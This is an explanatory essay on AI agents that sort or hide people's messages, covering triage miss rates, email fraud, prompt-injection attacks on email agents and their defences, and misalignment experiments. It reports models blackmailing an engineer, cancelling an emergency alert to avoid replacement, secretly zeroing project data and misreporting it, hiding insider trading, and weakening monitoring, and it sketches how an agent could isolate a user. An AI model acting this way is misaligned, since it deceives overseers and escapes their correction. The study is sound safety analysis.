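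Sales commission is more relevant than labelled adverts to what agents hide, because users can see both an answer and the labelled advert below it. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged shops a fee on each sale and said that products available this way got no preference in the results. But it also said that when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether a shop offered this form of checkout, along with price, availability and other factors. OpenAI's reason was convenience for users, and one-click buying is convenient. Still, a shop could rank lower because it did not pay the fee, and users would see the ranking but not the reason for it.

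That preference was public, and it concerned OpenAI's partners, not its own products. Neither the Commission's two cases nor any experiment described so far shows an operator steering an inbox or search agent towards its own products. The Commission studied results pages. In the experiment where agents buried messages about billing complaints, Zaman and colleagues wrote the hidden instructions themselves.

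Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues note in *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (2026) that most of the evidence on AI as an intermediary comes from chatbots and from systems that answer questions with web results, because agents that act for users are still new. The lack of a proven case of an agent favouring its operator is therefore only mildly reassuring. Few people have had time to look, and from outside, an agent steered by its operator would look much like one with a preference nobody intended.

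### Agents that answer only to the user

One response is to build agents whose operators have nothing to sell. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, compare a lawyer, who represents one client, with a matchmaker, who deals with both sides and may profit from the match. They expect that, by default, large platforms and AI companies that hope to become platforms will build "platform agents", which work like the matchmaker. They want governments and developers to promote "agent advocates", which would act only for the user.

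Their argument is a prediction based on how platforms make money. Today a user who distrusts Amazon's ranking can look at another shop, and a guest who found a house through Airbnb can book a second stay directly with the owner. As people hand such tasks to agents, they will do less of this themselves. Switching agents will also become harder, because a new agent would lack the information the old one had gathered over years of use.

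Kapoor and colleagues think advocates need three kinds of support:

- **Models and computing power that platforms don't control.** A small company that builds its agent on a platform's model depends on that platform's goodwill.
- **Shared technical standards.** Agents need common ways to communicate, credentials that show who is responsible for them, and clearing houses that check transactions for fraud.
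- **Competition rules.** Platforms will have a motive to block outside agents, so regulators may have to stop them.

The third is already in dispute. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services the same access to features on Android phones as its own Gemini. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) also requires Google to share search data with other search engines. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reports that Google challenged both requirements in September, citing privacy. (This appeal is separate from the case about favouring its own services in search.)

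Google has an obvious interest in keeping rivals out, but the privacy concern is real. An agent that reads someone's mail has access to their bank statements and medical letters, and a small company may protect them less well than Google does. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer an advocate to run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, but they accept that good models will be too large for most devices for some time. Outsiders can also attack an advocate with prompt injections, and criminals could use agents that no platform supervises. To counter misuse, they propose credentials and defensive agents that intercept harmful ones, but developers would still have to build most of these safeguards.

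Whether an independent agent is worth its price depends partly on how much a person spends through it. Suppose a biased agent's steering makes purchases 5% more expensive, and an independent agent costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. Someone who spends $3,000 a year would lose $150 to steering, so they would be better off with the biased agent. Someone who spends $10,000 would lose $500 and would be better off paying for the independent one, but they would need to know about the loss to realise this. These figures leave out harms that don't show up in a price, such as a job advert or news story that the agent never passed on.

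Users may also prefer a platform's agent for its convenience, since it comes with an account they already have and can draw on data from the operator's other services. Google's flight and hotel boxes were similarly convenient, and many people presumably found them useful. But integration doesn't guarantee a better agent, as Siegler's experience with Google's Tasks suggests.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the companies behind advocates would face the same temptations as everyone else, and might start taking commission once they had enough users. Even an honest business model would remove only one of the reasons an agent might leave something out, and users would still have to watch for the others. The agents that recommended more expensive flights to the rich had no operator with a stake in the sale, and Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent, which deleted her email, was open-source software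 running on her own computer.

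## Warnings lost in automated sorting at work

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. Before the stock market opened that morning, the firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails about an error caused by the same fault. The emails reached their intended recipients, but nobody acted on them.

The case shows what can go wrong with warnings in an ordinary company, even though nobody gained from hiding the emails. No AI agent was involved, but one that sorts a company's mail could fix such problems or make them worse.

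### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012 it was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, later investigated. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the fault arose:

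1. Knight wanted the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
2. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the setting still switched on Power Peg.
3. Power Peg used to stop sending orders once a customer had all the shares they wanted. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares and had not retested Power Peg, so it no longer knew when to stop.

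At 8:01 a.m. an internal system began sending emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

When trading began, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, and Knight traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which gave those servers the same fault. The emails could have pointed them to Power Peg, but nobody used them to diagnose the fault either.

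The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by monitoring the emails or by having a second person check the installation. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

The warning in the emails is more obvious now than it would have been that morning. Knight had meant to get rid of Power Peg, so "Power Peg disabled" sounds almost reassuring. It was alarming only to someone who knew that the new code should have removed Power Peg altogether.

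### Not sent, not ranked, or ignored

An organisation can lose a warning in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

**No one sends the warning.** Knight monitored risk mainly through a screen that people had to watch, because it raised no automatic alerts. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the screen didn't show the limit, so they had to know it already. The remedy is to create an automatic alert.

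**The warning arrives, but nothing marks it as important.** This happened to the 97 emails, which needed to be included in the monitoring system or assigned to someone to read.

**People can ignore a warning even when it arrives marked as important.** This is common in hospitals, where monitors sound so many alarms that staff stop responding to some of them. Adding more alerts, or making them louder, can make the problem worse.

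A triage agent could help most with messages that nobody has ranked, because it can read all the automated emails that staff don't have time to read. But an agent that learned from its users' behaviour, as Gmail's Priority Inbox did, would have learned from Knight's staff to rank these emails as unimportant. A language model could judge the emails by their text instead, but it would need to know the history of Power Peg. It might also summarise the 97 emails as "routine order rejections", which would be accurate enough but would make them even easier to overlook.

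### Why people ignore alarms

Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response to alarms when most alarms prove false or trivial. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, between 86% and 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors are false, and intensive care nurses face an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. American health authorities have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

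Ignoring alarms in these conditions isn't simply careless. Suppose a patient's monitor sounds 200 alarms a day, 99% of them false, and each takes two minutes to check properly. A nurse who checked them all would spend more than six and a half hours a day on one patient's alarms and find two real problems.

Estimates of how many alarms are false vary widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which patients had about 950 alarms a day or more, of which 70.8% were valid and only 15.3% false. The estimates may differ partly because studies define "false" differently. If a patient's oxygen level dips and recovers within seconds, the alarm is valid but requires no action from the nurse. A nurse who hears hundreds of those a day may tire of them as much as of false ones.

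*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that intensive care nurses responded ineffectively to 61.1% of alarms before they received a manual on managing alarms, and to 53.1% afterwards. A response counted as ineffective if the nurse silenced, ignored or switched off the alarm without investigating, or responded late. Some of these responses may have been sensible, since rightly ignoring a false alarm would count as ineffective. The improvement could also have had other causes, as in any before-and-after comparison. Still, the high rate after nurses received the manual suggests that telling people to pay attention does little if the alarms themselves don't improve.

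### How many urgent messages AI triage misses

Software could instead pass on only the alarms that matter, but a study of messages from patients shows that current models are far from doing this reliably.

*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,000 text messages that patients sent to a clinical network in Virginia, Washington and Ohio. The patients were on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. Three doctors read each message without seeing any AI output and decided whether it described a hazard, such as a heart problem, an overdose or a mental health crisis. They found 165 urgent messages, about 8%.

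Basu and colleagues then gave the messages to several kinds of software. They instructed the language models to put patient safety first and to escalate when in doubt.

| Tool | Urgent messages missed, out of 165 | False alarms, out of 1,835 other messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 112 | 252 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 116 | 237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 162 | 10 |
| Triage system already in use, set to raise few alarms | 161 | 6 |
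| The same system, set to raise many alarms | 11 | 1,674 |
| Simple word-frequency classifier | 5 | 1,665 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude missed about 70% of the urgent messages, and Gemini missed nearly all of them. Showing each model eight similar messages with the doctors' verdicts made GPT-5.5 and Claude miss more urgent messages.

A clinic using these models would learn very little from the fact that a message wasn't flagged. Of the 1,695 messages that GPT-5.5 didn't flag, 112 (6.6%) were urgent, compared with 8.3% of all messages. Among the messages Gemini didn't flag, 8.2% were urgent, which is almost the same as the overall rate.

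These results may be worse than a clinic would get in practice. Each tool saw one short message, with no medical record and no chance to ask the patient a question. The patients were also unusual, averaging four emergency department visits a year. Newer models may do better. But patients send short messages in everyday language, and a system that decides which ones a doctor reads first has to work from them.

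The models are harder to compare with people. Medical assistants or care coordinators usually read such messages first, so a fair test would give those staff the same 2,000 messages. The three doctors agreed closely about which messages were hazardous, which suggests that trained people can make the distinction fairly consistently. But doctors in a study probably read more carefully than a busy assistant does.

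*Triage of Patient Messages Sent to the Eye Clinic* (Alsumait, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) compared recommendations from GPT-4, a much older model, and a doctor in training on how soon 139 patients should come in. They agreed on 60% of the messages. GPT-4 recommended an earlier visit than the doctor in 33% and a later one in 6.5%, or nine cases, three of which could have led to harm. One of those patients had shingles on his face and increasingly blurred vision. The doctor recommended seeing him within 72 hours and GPT-4 within one to two weeks. The shingles turned out to have affected his eye.

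GPT-4 was mostly too cautious in the eye clinic study, while the newer models in Basu's study missed most of the urgent messages. The difference in tasks may explain some of this. In the eye clinic, every patient got an appointment and the model only chose when, whereas in Basu's study a message either raised an alarm or didn't. The eye clinic study treated the doctor's decision as correct, so it couldn't show how often the doctor was wrong.

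A low overall error rate can hide a high rate of missed emergencies. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review published in October 2026, found that between 2% and 17% of AI assessments rated a case as less urgent than it was, though none of the studies it covered reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. The percentages are of all assessments, including those of patients who had nothing urgent. Counted the same way, GPT-5.5's 112 misses in Basu's study are 5.6% of the 2,000 messages, but they are 68% of the 165 urgent ones.

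### Fewer alarms and costlier misses

The two rows for the triage system in Basu's table show the trade-off clearly because they describe the same system at different thresholds. At one threshold, it flagged ten messages, four of them urgent. At the other, it found 154 urgent messages but flagged 91% of everything patients sent.

Basu and colleagues tried many combinations of tools and found none that caught 80% of urgent messages and also correctly screened out 80% of the rest. They considered two arrangements usable with a clinician's review. Out of every 1,000 messages, the more sensitive one sent 878 to the clinician and missed 5 that were urgent. The clinician is spared 122 messages, 5 of them urgent, so many clinics would do better to read everything.

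Whether the quieter system is safer depends on how staff respond to the alarms. Per 1,000 messages, GPT-5.5 would raise about 153 alarms and catch 26 or 27 of the 82 or 83 urgent messages, all of which would be handled if staff dealt properly with every alarm. The other system would raise 878 alarms. If staff were as tired as the intensive care nurses were before the manual and dealt properly with only 39% of those alarms, they would handle about 30 urgent messages, slightly more than with GPT-5.5. Most urgent messages would be missed with either system. However, those that tired staff skip would still be in a queue marked for attention, where a colleague may find them, while those GPT-5.5 failed to flag would be among 847 messages that nobody has a reason to open.

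Cutting false alarms can also make each remaining miss more harmful, because it encourages over-reliance. People over-rely on a system when they stop checking for themselves because it is usually right, as Siegler did with his inbox. Suppose a filter misses 40 urgent messages a month. The staff distrust it, so they skim the rest of the mail and find half of the missed messages, leaving 20 unanswered. An improved filter misses only 20 and raises few false alarms, so the staff come to trust it and stop skimming. All 20 then go unanswered, the same number as before.

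The staff have saved time, but the patients are no safer. Each miss now does twice as much damage on average, because the half that staff used to catch now go unnoticed. Once people stop checking, a missed message can go unread for a very long time. This raises L in the rule for showing an item, p × L > c, so the filter should let more through. A clinic that keeps the threshold that worked well during the trial, when staff still read everything, will be using one that is too high.

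### The agent that could cancel an alarm

The filters described so far lost warnings by mistake. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether a model would suppress one deliberately, in a set of experiments called "Agentic Misalignment". *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated situations, such as a fictional company whose internal email they could read. In the best-known experiment, a model learned from the emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the engineer in 96% of runs.

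In a more extreme version, an executive was in mortal danger in a server room. According to VentureBeat, the model could cancel the emergency alert, a function the company had intended for drills. The executive's plans conflicted with the model's goal and included replacing the model. Most models cancelled the alert, and in the story the executive died as a result.

This is the experiment most relevant to gatekeeping, because the model only had to stop a message and didn't need to threaten or deceive anyone. If a real agent did the same, the people who should have come to help would hear no alarm and wouldn't know that one had been stopped.

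Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived" and said it didn't think anyone would set up current models this way. The researchers had also left the models little choice but to fail at their goal or cause harm. A real agent would usually have other options, such as telling someone about the conflict. The test shows that models could take such an action under pressure, but it gives very little evidence of how often they would.

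Another objection is that the models were playing a part in what looked like a thriller. Later Anthropic research partly supports this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think older Claude models treated such prompts as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as they expected an AI in that story would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. But an agent that cancels a real alarm because the situation resembles a film does as much harm as one that cancels it to avoid being shut down. The Next Web (2026) makes a similar point.

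Newer Claude models do much better on these tests. According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's agentic misalignment evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues report experiments on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, so their results don't directly show what newer models would do with the emergency alert.

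A model's low score may not carry over to other situations, depending on how it was trained. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on invented situations similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. In situations unlike that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas carried over better, even though this training was less similar to the tests. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that doesn't interfere with the executive's alarm also won't interfere with, for example, a complaint about its own performance.

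*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found newer models suppressing information in other ways. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project to remove certain concepts from a model. It had objected to the experiment, and its manager had overruled it. In one run, it secretly replaced the project's data with zeros so that the experiment would run normally but change nothing. It then posted a status report that called the run successful and left out the change. It admitted what it had done only when the manager asked directly whether the summary omitted any changes.

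Gemini interfered in secret in 11 of 20 runs. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 did so, in one run, though most of them sometimes blocked or altered the work openly. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and had adjusted the scenario partly to Gemini, so readers can't use these figures to rank the models. Gemini also mentioned in 12 runs that it might be in a test. Even so, the status report is a realistic example of how a company could lose a warning, because most of what managers know about an agent's work may come from summaries that the agent writes.

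### Teams in which no agent deals with the problem

A warning can also get lost when no agent has a reason to hide it. Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and each may leave a problem for another. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people. It may have happened at Knight, where the emails went to a group and no procedure made anyone responsible for them.

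*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on two programming tasks. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers, and all nine ran on the same Claude model.

In the first, they built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27, which raised the average cost to $1,445. The budget allowed the program to treat no more than 14. The agents therefore had to decide whether patients' lives or the budget mattered more.

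In the second task, they built a news recommender that picked 50 of 90 articles. It was supposed to attract 5 million views and include almost no misinformation. This was impossible too, because half of the articles were misinformation and those tended to be the popular ones.

The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety than a single agent using the same model. In the first task, safety means the share of sepsis cases caught, and in the second, it means the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

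| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the smallest gap between a team and a single agent on the news task and the largest on the sepsis task. An operator who had tested it only on news would not have known that a team of these agents would miss about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than one agent working alone.

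To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' logs. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it was missing sick patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it. Some argued that it didn't need fixing, some said it was another agent's job, and some finished their own part without mentioning it. People usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, but here eight agents could each do their job properly and still produce a dangerous program.

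In the sepsis task, these differences in testing, discovering and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. In the news task they accounted for only 16%, so something else must have caused most of the gap. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not assign them, so even the 84% is a correlation.

The most reliable remedy combined two changes. The manager wrote a document stating what the whole system had to do to be safe, and made one agent, the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it. Averaged over the five models, the combination raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the document alone. In the news task, the combination helped less, and the safety lead alone made no clear difference.

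Several remedies did not work reliably, including having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system, and requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. Agents can only report problems they have noticed, and those that never ran the finished program had little to report. The safety lead, by contrast, was assigned to look for problems and had the power to act on them.

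Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately set goals that were impossible to meet, so their study can't show how large the gap would be in ordinary work. They tested only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as correct, although someone could reasonably weigh money and safety differently.

Teams of agents can also actively commit misconduct. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave older open models a confidential tip about a merger in a simulated investment firm. Single agents traded on it illegally in 35% of runs, and teams of three did so in 68%. The agents that traded nearly always hid the reason from their manager, even when the manager asked about it. Single agents and teams kept up the deception at similar rates, in 88% and 91% of the runs in which they had traded.

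### Warnings about the agent itself

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its own agents had weakened its safety monitoring. A company that lets an agent sort its alerts should therefore consider how that agent handles alerts about itself. These might include a notice that a program has deleted 1,200 emails, a customer's complaint that nobody replies any more, or a security warning about a login from the agent's account.

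Warnings about an agent should reach a person without passing through that agent, even if it has no aims of its own, because the fault that triggers a warning can also block it. When Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent lost the instruction to wait for her approval, it had no reason to treat its deletions as a problem, so it would have had no reason to highlight an email about them. An outsider who takes control of an agent through a prompt injection can also tell it to archive the security team's messages.

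An ordinary audit could easily overlook an agent that hides warnings about itself. Suppose a company receives 10,000 warnings a year, 100 of which concern faults in the agent that sorts them. The agent hides 5% of the other warnings but 90% of those about itself. In total it hides 585 warnings, or 5.9%, which is close to the 5% it would hide if it treated all warnings alike. An auditor who checked 200 warnings at random would see about two that concerned the agent.

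Giving these warnings to a second AI agent is better than giving them to the first, but the two may have the same bias. Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which Claude had refused on ethical grounds, and asked them to judge whether the AI had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always "no". When Claude Mythos Preview was told that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse, it answered "yes" 86% of the time. When it was told that a "yes" would help train them not to refuse, it answered "yes" only 17% of the time.

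Under the first instruction, judge models from other companies were wrong in at most about 14% of cases. But the transcripts concerned things that Claude models care about, so other models might fail on other subjects. Stricter definitions cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 7%, mainly because it then often declined to answer. A company can at least see a refusal and ask a person to read the transcript.

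The simplest arrangement is to send warnings about the agent to a named person by text message, or to a mailbox that the agent can't open. The agent also shouldn't be able to turn off these warnings. In the emergency test, the model could cancel the alert only because someone had given it a function intended for drills.

This channel has to carry few warnings, or the person who receives them will begin to ignore them as well. A company might reserve it for a few events, such as bulk deletions, changes to the agent's permissions and any attempt to turn off monitoring. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders going in. That morning 212 orders went into the faulty code and millions came out, so a simple, separate program that counted both could have raised the alarm without anyone having to read an email about Power Peg.

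## Cutting a person off by controlling their incoming messages

In business email fraud, criminals impersonate an executive or a supplier to get a company to pay them. Some also hide replies and warnings from their victims, whereas nobody was trying to hide Knight Capital's 97 emails. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, recorded $3 billion in losses from this kind of fraud in 2025, though that includes cases in which nobody hid any mail.

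An AI agent that sorts someone's mail could hide messages in much the same way, either because an outsider has taken control of it or because it has an aim that conflicts with the user's.

### How intruders hide a fraud from its victim

In April 2018 the chief financial officer of Unatrac, which handles export sales for the machinery maker Caterpillar, typed his password into a fake login page. An intruder then logged in to his account at least 464 times over two weeks, according to the FBI agent Ward (2019) in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant*, and emailed the company's finance staff payment requests with fake invoices. The staff made about 15 payments, totaling nearly $11 million.

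The intruder also set up mailbox rules, which automatically file, forward or delete certain messages. These rules took emails to and from the finance staff out of the officer's inbox and marked them as read. The intruder created the first rule on 10 April, the day before the first payment, and created or changed rules on seven occasions in all.

The officer's other mail presumably arrived as usual, so his inbox would have looked normal. The finance staff wrote to their boss's real address and couldn't tell that he wasn't seeing their emails. Suppose each payment had a 10% chance of prompting someone to email him a question. Without the rules, the chance that at least one question reached him over 15 payments would have been 79%.

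Unatrac recovered very little of the money. In 2021 a judge sentenced Obinwanne Okeke, a Nigerian businessman, to 10 years in prison for his part in this and other frauds, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nigerian National Sentenced to Prison for $11 Million Global Fraud Scheme*.

Thieves who break into an email account can also set mailbox rules that hide warnings of fraud from its owner. When someone changes the bank account for an employee's salary, payroll software often emails the employee to check. Microsoft found that thieves who broke into university staff's email accounts in 2025 set rules to delete these emails, then redirected the salaries to themselves.

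Intruders have to decide how much to hide from an account's owner. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Benko, Margolis and colleagues, 2014) studied Google accounts that criminals had taken over by hand. Some hijackers locked the owner out, which stopped the owner from warning friends but made it obvious that something was wrong. Others let the owner keep using the account and hid only the messages connected with the fraud.

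The security company Proofpoint has seen both approaches more recently. It found a malicious rule in about 10% of the compromised accounts it studied in late 2025 (*Mailbox rules in O365*). Some intruders in university accounts hid all of the owner's incoming mail so they could send as much spam as possible before anyone stopped them. Intruders seeking a particular payment hid much less. In one case, the intruder set a rule to hide any warnings from colleagues, then sent those colleagues a fraudulent email.

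### How these frauds come to light

Victims often first find out from something outside the hidden messages. Norfund, the Norwegian government's investment fund for developing countries, lost $10 million that it had meant to lend to a microfinance institution in Cambodia (Norfund, 2020). Thieves falsified messages between the fund and the borrower, and the money went to Mexico on 16 March. Norfund discovered the theft 45 days later, when the thieves tried again. It said the manipulated messages were a major reason for the delay, but did not say whether the thieves had used mailbox rules.

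In a payroll theft, the mail system records the new rule and the deleted notices, and the payroll system records the new bank account. Microsoft says investigators need to compare the two sets of records to detect the whole scheme. An employee who has neither would probably find out when their pay doesn't arrive.

A company can miss a malicious email rule even after its bank warns it about possible fraud. The FBI's *Cyber Criminals Exploit Email Rule Vulnerability* (2020) explains that a rule set in the web version of an email program may not appear in the desktop version, so a company that audits only the desktop version can overlook it. A medical equipment company that saw only its desktop rules lost $175,000 in August 2020. According to Proofpoint, malicious rules also stay active after a password change.

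The FBI recommends that staff ask their managers about suspicious payment requests before authorising them. At Unatrac, an email to the chief financial officer would have gone into the hidden folder, but a phone call would probably have exposed the fraud.

### How people isolate other people

Isolation also plays a part in domestic abuse and in closed political and religious groups. The sociologist Evan Stark, who popularised the term "coercive control", counted isolation among the main tactics that abusive men use against their partners. A person who loses touch with friends and family loses practical help and people who might tell them that the partner's behaviour isn't normal. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people who had been through political "thought reform" in China in the 1950s. He used the term "milieu control" for control over what a person sees, hears, reads and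 says.

This work is only loosely related to AI. An abusive partner can use fear, money and violence as well as isolation, so it is hard to say how much harm hiding messages would do on its own. A user can also switch off an email agent or phone a sister without fearing the agent.

Filtering is also harder to notice than a partner driving friends away, because people usually know when their friends have stopped visiting. If an agent hides friends' emails, the person may think that the friends never wrote, while the friends think that their emails are being ignored. After three unanswered emails, a friend may stop writing.

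### When an outsider controls the agent

The intruder at Unatrac needed the officer's password, but an email containing a prompt injection may be enough when an AI agent manages the inbox. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested this on email agents.

A 2026 revision of the study tested agents built with four common software frameworks and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each attack email disguised the attacker's request as routine mailbox maintenance. Of 480 attacks, 353 succeeded (74%). The rate ranged from 58% for Claude to 85% for DeepSeek V3.2. Simpler attacks, which openly told the agent to do something else, worked less than 10% of the time.

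Two of the four kinds of attack affected what the owner could see:

- **False output.** The agent showed the owner text that the attacker had chosen instead of the real email. This worked 79% of the time.
- **Mailbox damage.** The agent deleted particular emails or filled the drafts folder with junk. This worked 71% of the time, but the figure doesn't separate deletions from junk drafts.

The other two kinds stole private mail and sent fraudulent messages to the owner's contacts.

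Wu and colleagues also tested 63 real applications and hijacked all of them, usually within two attempts. But in this part of the study they tried only to steal data, so the success rate doesn't measure how often an outsider could make a real product hide mail. They also didn't test whether one email could make an agent keep hiding later messages, as a mailbox rule does. Blocking every later warning is harder than deleting an email that has already arrived.

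Of the 63 applications, 57 could act without asking the user. Asking for approval would help against deletions, but not against false output, which involves no action to approve.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| General precautions in the agent's instructions or input | 71–73% |
| Instructions not to trust claims about the state of the mailbox | 61% |
| Another model looking for signs of an attack | 70–71% |
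| Limits on which tools the agent may use for the task | 27% |
| A check that its actions fit the user's request | 38% |
| Wu's own prototype | 0% |

The prototype asks the email provider whether the problem described in the email is real, then checks whether the agent's response is reasonable and fits the user's task. It stopped every attack, but Wu and colleagues designed it for this kind of attack. An attacker who gave the agent a different excuse might still get past it.

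Wu and colleagues reported the problems to 67 companies and projects. When this version of the study came out, only 22 had acknowledged them, and the flaws were still unfixed.

### What an agent would need to isolate someone

An agent might also hide messages without an outsider's involvement. Suppose an official decides each year whether her department will keep using an AI agent, and the same agent sorts her email, summarises her work chat and screens her calls. An engineer finds that the agent has been falsifying records and tries to tell her. If the agent has come to value staying in use, it has a reason to block the engineer's messages. To keep her from finding out, it would need four things.

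**The agent must control most of the official's channels.** Hiding the engineer's email achieves little if the engineer can also reach the official through a text message that the agent can't read or a conversation in a corridor.

Knowing who might warn the official is probably the easiest requirement for her agent to meet. Benko and colleagues found that hijackers spent three minutes on average deciding whether an account was worth exploiting, whereas the agent may have read years of her mail and know exactly who checks its work. It would be less prepared for a warning from a stranger, such as a journalist, which it would have to recognise from the text.

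**Persistence.** The agent also has to stop the engineer's second and third attempts. Many agents lose track of earlier instructions over long periods, as Summer Yue's did, and could lose track of their own plans in the same way. But an agent may not need a plan. If training has left it tending to rank criticism of itself as unimportant, it can make the same choice every time without remembering the last one.

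The engineer will expect an answer and may notice if none comes. At Norfund, the thieves dealt with this by falsifying messages between the two sides. An agent that can send replies on its own could likewise tell the engineer that the official is looking into it.

### Three channels and one warning

The number of channels matters less than whether the same agent controls them. Suppose the engineer sends one warning by email, work chat and text message, and a separate filter on each channel blocks 95% of such warnings. If the filters make their decisions independently, the chance that all three block it is

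0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

Now suppose the official replaces one of the filtered channels with an unfiltered one that works only half the time, such as a colleague who sometimes forgets to pass things on. The chance that she hears nothing falls to

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 45%

If a single agent controls all three channels, it will probably judge the warning the same way each time. If it blocks the email, it will also block the chat message and the text, so the chance that all three fail stays close to 95%.

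| How the warning travels | Chance that she hears nothing |
|---|---|
| Three channels with independent filters | 86% |
| Two channels with independent filters and one unfiltered channel | 45% |
| Three channels with the same agent | About 95% |
| Two channels with the same agent and one unfiltered channel | About 48% |

Using different filters on the three channels lowers the risk by only about nine percentage points. Leaving one channel unfiltered roughly halves the risk, even if that channel is unreliable and the same agent controls the other two. The official would therefore gain more from having coffee with the engineer every week than from buying a second and third AI agent.

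The result holds only if the unfiltered channel is separate from the agent. If the colleague uses the agent's summary of the week to decide what to pass on, the agent controls that channel too.

### How likely this is

No agent in the incidents or experiments described so far isolated its user to protect an aim of its own. The closest cases are tests involving a single message, such as the one in which an email assistant could ignore a colleague's recommendation to replace it. Anthropic's emergency alert test also required only one decision. Neither test shows that a model would, or could, keep someone uninformed for months.

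There are good reasons to doubt that an agent could cut a person off this way. It would have to block every warning, because one that gets through is enough to alert the user. If an agent has a 95% chance of blocking each warning, and the warnings are independent, its chance of blocking 14 in a row is just under half. Officials also get information from deputies, in meetings and by telephone, and an engineer who gets no answer about falsified records may well go to somebody else.

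An agent with this much access might also have easier ways to achieve its goal than controlling someone's messages. When Gemini secretly changed a project's data in Lynch's test, it only had to leave the change out of its own report.

But an agent may not need to isolate anyone completely or for long. The Unatrac payments took nine days, and the intruder hid only the mail to and from one team. If the official reviews the agent's contract on Friday, the agent may only need to hold back the engineer's email until Monday. It could then deliver the email, and the delay would look like an ordinary mistake.

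An agent could also do this better than a mailbox rule. A rule that filters by sender or phrase will miss a warning that someone else words differently. A language model could recognise that "Can you ring me before you sign anything?" is probably a warning, even though it mentions neither the agent nor the records.

Companies are giving agents more of the access they would need to isolate someone, as with OpenAI's dots and Google's plans for Gmail. People have ordinary reasons to want agents to have this access. For example, an agent that handles every channel can spot that an email and a text message are about the same meeting.

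The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that agents don't do this. The frauds at Unatrac and Norfund were discovered after money went missing. If an agent hid a warning only to stay in use, no money would go missing, and the official would renew its contract thinking nobody had complained.

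## Ways to inspect and control what an agent discards

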